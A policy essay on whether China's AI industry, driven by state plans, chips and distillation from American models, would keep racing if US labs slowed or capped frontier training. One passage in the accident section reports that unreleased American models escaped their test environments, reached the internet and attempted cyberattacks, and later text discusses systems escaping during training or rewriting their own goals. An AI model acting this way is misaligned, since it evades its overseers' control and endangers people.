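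Officials can decide whose chips companies buy, or at least make the choice easy through incentives, which Charles Sun of Yale lists in the same forum. The finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs at some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Zhipu adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon before planners had finished the fifteenth plan, because public-sector customers had come to expect it. Sun concludes that the state arranges the market so that firms follow its priorities before they have to, rather than telling them which models to build.

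These incentives may slow work on frontier models in the short run. A company that trains on weaker domestic chips helps China's chipmakers but probably finishes its next model later than it would with American chips.

National laboratories matter less in AI than in fusion or quantum computing. The fifteenth plan has them lead major state research projects, and the government intends to make an early start on a new set of megaprojects for 2035. But companies such as Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba make the Chinese models that come closest to the American ones.

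The state's power is clearest in registration, although registration can't produce better models. Companies that offer AI to the public have to register their algorithms and pass security assessments, so officials can hold a product back, but they have mostly chosen not to. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, describes an approach the fifteenth plan calls "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a technology spread and step in quickly once a problem becomes visible. She warns that swings from leniency to intervention can frighten investors, as they did in an earlier crackdown on internet companies.

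### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the best test of who sets the pace, because it came close to the frontier without being a national champion. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. The fourteenth five-year plan was already two years old, so its drafters cannot have had the company in mind. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, recalls that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before early 2025, when the success of its models cut about a trillion dollars from the value of American technology stocks. Liang has said publicly that he wants to build AGI, a more ambitious goal than any in the government's plans.

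DeepSeek gave away R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify it. Sun reads this as a commercial decision. A company short of computing power can't easily win by running the biggest model, so it may do better by publishing its model and competing on efficiency.

The government then took up the idea. AI Plus has a section on open-source AI, and in the March 2026 work report the premier credited Chinese models with leading the open-source field. Tilly Zhang, an analyst at Gavekal Dragonomics, told CNA that earlier reports hadn't mentioned open source, and that she believes China has since made it a "flagship strategy". Officials had endorsed open source in general terms six years before DeepSeek existed, when the 2017 plan included "open-source and open" as another of its four principles, but DeepSeek gave them a reason to care about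 it.

DeepSeek has less freedom in choosing its chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the company is trying to move from foreign chips to Huawei's and has to rewrite software that it built for Nvidia's system. The move shows that DeepSeek's timetable depends on decisions that its founder doesn't make. It isn't good evidence of how much influence Beijing has, because American export rules and Chinese subsidies both push the company toward Huawei's chips.

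One company may be a lucky exception, but Gul argues more broadly that China has dozens of competing AI developers and that the leader keeps changing. DeepSeek led in 2025, and by late 2026 Moonshot's Kimi models had passed it on some rankings. That turnover is hard to reconcile with a schedule set in Beijing. It also means that trouble at any one company, whether from regulators or a chip shortage, wouldn't necessarily hold back the rest.

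### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Several organisations measured the gap in 2026 and got quite different results. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* covers a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government agency, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* covers one by the UK's AI Security Institute. The remaining figures come from Mint and Tom's Hardware.

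| Who measured | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the leading US models | About 8 months behind, and widening |
| AI Security Institute | Leading Chinese open-weight models with closed frontier models | 4 to 7 months behind; 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Mozilla, September | All open-weight models with the frontier | 3 to 6 months behind |
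| Bloomberg Intelligence, October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Anthropic's model on the LiveBench test | Score 3% lower; the gap was 9% in May |
| Epoch AI | Zhipu's GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months behind |
| Artificial Analysis, November | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Fable 5.2 | 47 points against 65 |

Within about two months, the best Chinese model was 3 percent behind on one test and 28 percent behind on another. Part of the difference comes from the tests. The top models all score above 80 out of 100 on LiveBench, which leaves little room for a gap. Artificial Analysis had just made its index harder for Chinese models by adding, among other things, a measure of how often a model invents facts. Meanwhile, Anthropic had also released a stronger model.

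Test results also depend on whether developers have seen the questions. The US agency used private tests and found DeepSeek V4 Pro weaker than DeepSeek's own report suggested. DeepSeek had compared the model with then-current American models, while the agency placed it nearer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. In mathematics, V4 Pro almost matched the best models. The Decoder cautions that the agency probably has political interests. It also notes that Artificial Analysis, using public models and an independent index, showed a fairly steady gap at the time.

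Chinese models can also lead on particular tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its release, the first Chinese model to do so.

If American labs are improving faster than they were a year ago, a six-month lag behind them is now a larger difference in ability than it was then. The British and American figures could then both be right, because Chinese companies could be reaching each level sooner after the Americans but still be further behind them in ability at any given moment.

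Even so, most of the estimates fall between four and nine months, and that range is more useful for predicting when Chinese AI models will appear than anything in the plans. Adding about half a year to an American model's release date gives a rough date for when a Chinese company will release one as good. This method only works while American companies keep releasing better models and Chinese companies keep up.

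Chinese AI companies may not keep up with American ones. Tom's Hardware expects the gap to reach as much as nine months, partly because the US Commerce Department has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases as a result. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip can do about 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 50 quadrillion. At a meeting in January, Chinese executives estimated that American computing infrastructure was ten to a hundred times as large as China's. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful than most of them and thought China could catch up in three to five years, but he named the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main obstacle. On this evidence, officials in Washington influence when the next Chinese model appears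 at least as much as planners in Beijing do.

### The dispute over distillation

Chinese companies may also depend on American models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a great many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the stronger model shows its reasoning step by step, the developer's model can learn from that too. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, and AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions.

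OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of using their models' outputs to build competing models. The practice is not in itself illegal, but both companies forbid their customers to do it.

The dispute is partly about how much distillation matters. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese labs owe their great advances of recent years to distillation, but several of the leading Chinese labs deny this. Both sides have something to gain, since the accusation strengthens the American case for tighter controls and the denial protects the Chinese companies' reputation for research.

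Distillation would fit the pattern of the gap rather well, although DeepSeek's published work on efficiency is evidence that its engineers do more than copy. A company that learns from another's released models will tend to release its own some months later, and these will come close to the originals on the kinds of question it collected but do worse on unfamiliar ones. The US agency found DeepSeek V4 Pro weakest on abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development, although a shortage of computing power could produce much the same result.

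American companies are making their models harder to distill, which provides a rough test of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October, and developers increasingly hide their models' step-by-step reasoning. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is already struggling with this. If distillation accounted for most of Chinese models' progress, they should fall noticeably further behind during 2027. But restrictions on rented chips tightened in the same months and would also widen the gap, so the two effects will be hard to separate.

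## Whether Chinese AI would stay on course if the West slowed

Chinese companies would probably slow down when American companies do if much of their progress depends on American models. Otherwise, they could use the time to catch up and move ahead. The question became practical on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI developers to slow their most advanced work. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him the same weekend.

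Amodei doesn't want companies to stop training models. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes a plan with three parts: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries and, eventually, worldwide coordination. Only the last part needs China's cooperation. *OpenAI proposes limits for superintelligent AI* (UA.News) reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most powerful models in September to work on safety. On 30 November, the company proposed limits for the whole industry, partly because pausing alone had put it at a disadvantage.

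### Who expects what

Amodei thinks China would carry on. In a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, because "unpaced" Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House, said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, as Qi (2026) reports in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. President Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

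CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump also said the American lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". If he is right, by Amodei's reasoning American companies could slow down for a year without falling behind.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China would slow too. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who keeps up with much less effort by riding close behind the leader. Chinese companies can distill American models, copy methods that American companies have already tested, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for far less. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would lose this advantage.

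Qian, a researcher at the research organisation GovAI, thinks that China's engineers, electricity and data, often cited by people who expect it to pull ahead, wouldn't matter much during a slowdown. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace missing chips. Only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese, so companies in both countries train on much the same, mostly Western, internet. Her argument is convincing for a slowdown of some months, but over several years China could build chip factories and put its spare electricity to use.

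The disagreement mostly disappears for milder measures. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reviewed the rules then under discussion in the United States, such as requirements to publish a safety policy and test whether a model can attack critical infrastructure, and found them cheap to follow. Such rules would hardly change the pace of American AI development, so China would have little to respond to.

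*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that Beijing will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, but that the United States could still get a mutual deal if it is prepared to threaten to throttle Chinese AI. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, believes such a deal would need shared self-interest rather than trust, and that important groups may ignore the idea until one of the two governments shows interest in it. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, doubts the common American belief that China will never slow down. He notes that much American policy, including the export controls on chips, rests on that belief.

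### What following is worth in months

How much Chinese AI would slow depends on how far behind it would be without American help. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, and adds about two months to account for models that American companies have not yet released. The top American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese labs. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank also cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that this alone should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation reduces that lead by about six and a half months.

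Sixteen is four doublings, so on these figures each doubling of computing power adds a little over three months to the lead. We can use this to estimate roughly how the lead would change if American labs gave up some of their computing power, but the result depends on whether distillation always cuts the lead by six and a half months or always cuts it in half. IFP's estimate fits both.

| Computing power US labs give up | Lead from computing power alone | Lead left if distillation wins back 6.5 months | Lead left if it wins back half |
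|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | About 10 months | About 3 months | About 5 months |
| Three-quarters | 6.5 months | None | About 3 months |

This agrees with ChinaTalk's conclusion that the United States would lose a good part of its lead under such restrictions, but probably not all of it. However, the arithmetic only covers a single cut, after which American models keep improving at their old rate. If a cap stopped them from improving, the lead would shrink by a month every month.

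Delaying releases might leave the real gap between American and Chinese companies about the same. If American companies kept each new model to themselves for another six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait six more months to learn from it.

These estimates rest on little evidence, and IFP had to rely heavily on a few experiments that DeepSeek published with R1. Chinese engineers may also have become better at getting results from few chips. ChinaTalk doubts this would help them much, because companies with more computing power can run more experiments and so should find at least as many shortcuts.

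Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If the defences hold, Chinese companies will be learning much less from American models by the time a slowdown starts. The United States would begin with a longer lead, but its slowdown would slow China less. Amodei wants the lead to be as large as possible before companies slow down, so his plan gives up part of the effect on China that ChinaTalk is counting on.

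### What Chinese officials and scientists have said

Chinese officials have objected much more to the American terms than to the idea that AI is dangerous. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that on 14 September the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook. Guo was milder a day later, calling for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and for the United Nations to take the main role, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

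The essay gave Beijing an easy reason to object, because Amodei also wants to keep American restrictions on chips and chipmaking machines. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States denies China computing power. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, thinks China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause that American firms design. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), he calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing.

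In the same week as Guo's remarks, the Chinese government published the third version of its AI safety framework. It covers autonomous agents, cyberattacks and systems that might learn to improve themselves. It also stresses the need to watch for progress that outruns human control, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government have more in common than people might assume. But the framework recommends safeguards, and none of the accounts of it mentions a limit on training.

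Xi Jinping came closest to Amodei's language at the White House on 24 September, when he said that AI must remain "always under human control". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) also reports that Trump, in a post before the summit, said AI should stay "exactly where it is", and that he claimed China agreed. The two governments promised a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on risks, with a meeting due by November. By early December, nobody outside the governments seemed to know whether the channel or the dialogue was working, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, the two officials who might have followed up, apparently didn't meet about these plans at the November summit in Shenzhen.

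The clearest Chinese answers to the later proposals came from scientists. On 2 December, universities from Hong Kong, Beijing and Singapore held a forum on AI governance, which 谢 (2026) covered for Xinhua in *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理*. Amodei had by then called for a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, told the forum that "development is paramount". But he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, a concern fairly close to Amodei's.

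Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and the market to set the pace, and pointed out that civil aviation has strict safety rules and still innovates. He also called for a law requiring companies to report incidents. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits. Neither speaks for the government, which doesn't appear to have answered OpenAI's proposal by early December.

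*China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) offers the best explanation of why these positions fit together. Chinese companies are also working on recursive self-improvement, but they think the dangerous stage is a long way off because they have few chips and are progressing more slowly. Officials worry more about deepfakes of leaders, forbidden opinions on Taiwan, and chatbots that might help start a mass movement against the Party. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security listed six main risks that September, including a threat to the political regime.

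Calling for international rules also commits China to little. In November the foreign ministry asked for new United Nations rules on AI and cyberattacks, while rejecting a British warning about Chinese hacking (Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026)). Such rules would take years to agree and would not restrict Chinese developers in the meantime. Mint notes that senior people in China's AI industry have generally not asked to slow down, so their government faces much less pressure from inside the industry than Washington does.

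### A cap in July 2027

Suppose that on 1 July 2027 American developers stop training any model more capable than their best one. China signs no agreement, and the United States keeps its chip controls.

| Chinese activity | Who decides | Likely effect of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading agents and smart devices, connecting data centres, funding research | Central and local government, under existing plans | Very little |
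| Size, timing and release of the next frontier model | Companies and their investors, with officials able to block a release | Could go either way |
| Learning from newer American models | American companies | Ends once Chinese developers have caught up |
| Using advanced American chips, at home or rented abroad | Washington | None, unless the controls change |

Most of what the plans pay for would continue if the West slowed. A city that has promised 80 percent adoption of AI agents by the end of 2027 doesn't need better models than it already has. Research spending should keep growing by more than 7 percent a year, and the third chip fund would still have money to invest.

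Chinese companies trailing by seven months would match the best released American models around February 2028. If American companies had stronger unreleased models when the cap began, and then released them, Chinese companies would match those around April.

Chinese developers would find it harder to pass the American models than to catch up with them. A company that follows another can reuse its results. This puts it further along but doesn't make it faster, and the help ends once it reaches the last American model. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would trail by 13 to 14 months on their own. On that estimate, their own chips and research would bring them to the capped level only in August or September 2028. They are therefore more likely to take the lead late in 2028 than in February, after a period of slow progress.

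All these dates assume that Chinese developers can keep improving at the rate American ones did before the cap. They may not manage it, especially under the tighter American rules on rented chips. Beijing called those rules "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Catching up would also take longer if American progress sped up just before the cap. But if recursive self-improvement works with models at the capped level, a Chinese company could move ahead within weeks of catching up, without needing anyone to follow.

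It's also uncertain whether Chinese companies would try to pass the cap. Leading costs more than following, and much of the industry is losing money in a price war. A company in that position might match the capped American models, sell the result for less and leave the expensive experiments to others. But the first company to pass the cap would have the best model in the world to sell, and Chan finds that Chinese companies are already trying to go faster. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek would presumably not stop at the cap, because he wants to build AGI.

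### When Beijing could step in

China's political calendar offers several chances to change course, and most come too late to affect the first year of a cap.

| Date | Event | Months after the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2027 | Party congress chooses the leadership for five years | About 3 |
| February 2028 | Chinese models match released American ones, at the current lag | 7 |
| March 2028 | New government takes office; annual work report | 8 |
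| Mid-2028 | Mid-term evaluation of the fifteenth plan begins | About 12 |
| August–September 2028 | Chinese developers reach the capped level on their own strength | 13–14 |
| Autumn 2030 | Party recommendations for the next plan | About 39 |
| March 2031 | Next plan outline | 44 |

The congress would come almost at once, when its main political report was nearly finished. The drafters could add a sentence favouring speed or caution on AI, but hardly a programme. The work report of March 2028 looks more useful, since the premier used the 2024 report to announce AI Plus. The mid-term evaluation would come later still. The last one reached the legislature in December of the plan's third year, so on the same timetable the next would arrive in December 2028, when Chinese companies might already have taken the lead.

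China's leaders have rarely waited for the dates in their plans when they were in a hurry. The State Council stopped approving new reactors five days after the Fukushima earthquake. The 863 programme followed eight months after the scientists' letter proposing it, and the 2017 AI plan came nine months after the American reports on AI.

Stopping has been much quicker than speeding up, because a halt needs only an order, while a new programme needs people, money and equipment. In 2028, Beijing could hold its companies back within days by refusing to register new models, and it could presumably order the few companies near the frontier to stop training. It could just as quickly order companies to exploit the American cap, but they would still be short of chips.

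### From inertia to racing

China's plans are hard to stop and favour AI, but that doesn't show that China will race for the most powerful AI whatever other countries do. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) describes Chinese AI innovation as driven by state planning and American innovation as driven by private investment. But the aims it lists for Chinese policymakers are a self-reliant chip supply, greater efficiency and lower costs, none of which requires the world's best model. It identifies China's strength as physical AI, such as robots, which doesn't require the best model either.

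The contrast also seems too sharp, since DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund. Inertia in the planning system would keep ministries funding AI, but it is little help in predicting what Liang or his competitors will train next.

The only goal in the plans that concerns the frontier is for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, a goal measured against other countries. A cap would make it easier to reach, because American AI would stop advancing. Under the plan's text, officials might then push companies to take the lead while they could, or they might declare the goal met once Chinese models drew level and go back to worrying about jobs and chatbots.

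Inertia should matter for what China could do later. Chip funds, data centres and laboratories would keep growing during an American pause, even if nobody in China was racing when it began. If China's leaders decided in 2029 to build the strongest model they could, they would have considerably more resources to do it. The risk to the United States from a long pause therefore comes partly from ordinary Chinese spending unrelated to frontier AI.

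Leaders can also change course between plans, as Zhu Rongji did with his cuts and Wen Jiabao with his stimulus. A forecast for 2028 has to allow for either kind of decision, and the fifteenth plan gives few clues about which is more likely.

### Regulation, accident or agreement

China's response would probably depend on why the West had slowed. If American law had imposed the slowdown, Chinese policy would most likely not change. China kept both the 863 programme and its support for emerging industries after the foreign efforts that had encouraged them ended. These are loose comparisons, because in neither case did a rival hold back out of fear of the technology, but they give no reason to expect China to copy a restriction just because the United States has adopted it.

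The law's details would matter more to Chinese developers than whether it passed. Longer testing before release would delay them about as much as it would delay their American competitors. A hard cap on training would give them a chance to catch up in 2028. If Congress combined the cap with tighter chip controls, Chinese officials would have good grounds for calling it containment. The Chinese commentators Qi quotes already describe the American debate that way. Earlier restrictions led China to spend more on self-reliance, and these probably would too.

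Judging by nuclear power and high-speed rail, a visible accident is the most likely cause of a quick Chinese slowdown, but it would have to frighten ordinary people. Salib and Goldstein write that during 2026, several unreleased American models broke out of their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. China responded with statements and a new safety framework, and its companies kept releasing models. The incidents did no obvious harm to anyone in China, and officials could present them as an American failure.

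The record also suggests that a pause after an accident would be partial. The government let builders finish the reactors they had started, and research on new designs sped up. The AI equivalent would be a freeze on registering new public models while companies kept training models privately. That would protect the public from the next release but do little about a system that escaped during training.

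A Chinese model may soon provide an easier test. In June 2026 Tang Jie of Zhipu predicted that China would have a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos before the end of the year. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Mythos's hacking abilities alarmed the White House into requiring something close to prior approval for frontier models. It asks whether Xi would license such a model, lock it down or let the company release it. Chan finds that cybersecurity is one of the few large-scale AI dangers Beijing takes more seriously. If officials allowed a model of that kind to be released for anyone to download, it would be hard to believe that they would slow down over a danger abroad.

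China's plans would hardly obstruct a negotiated limit. The fifteenth outline gives no date for a frontier model, so Xi could agree to a limit whenever he chose, without the legislature having to amend anything. The obstacles are in the bargain itself, because freezing both sides where they stood would require China to accept second place, and letting China draw level first would require the United States to give up its lead. Salib and Goldstein propose penalising refusal, but American pressure has so far pushed Chinese leaders towards self-reliance rather than compromise. Trump told reporters after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

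Conditions have also worsened since then. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that the US-China trade truce is due to expire in January 2027 and that China's commerce ministry has accused Washington of using its limits on chips and remote computing to suppress Chinese AI. But some Chinese experts argue for cooperation in terms an American safety researcher might use. Chen (2026) argues in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that declaring a winner wouldn't remove the shared risks of AI.

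If the two governments agreed to limit training, Beijing could enforce the limit more easily than it enforced the energy cut of 2006–2010, because only a handful of Chinese developers are near the frontier, while the energy cut involved a thousand large companies and every province. The difficulty would be measuring what the developers do, since officials could change the method of calculation, as they did with the energy target for 2025. OpenAI has suggested basing limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A company's score depends on the text it chooses for the test, so for the limit to be meaningful, the negotiators would first have to agree on that text and on who runs the test.
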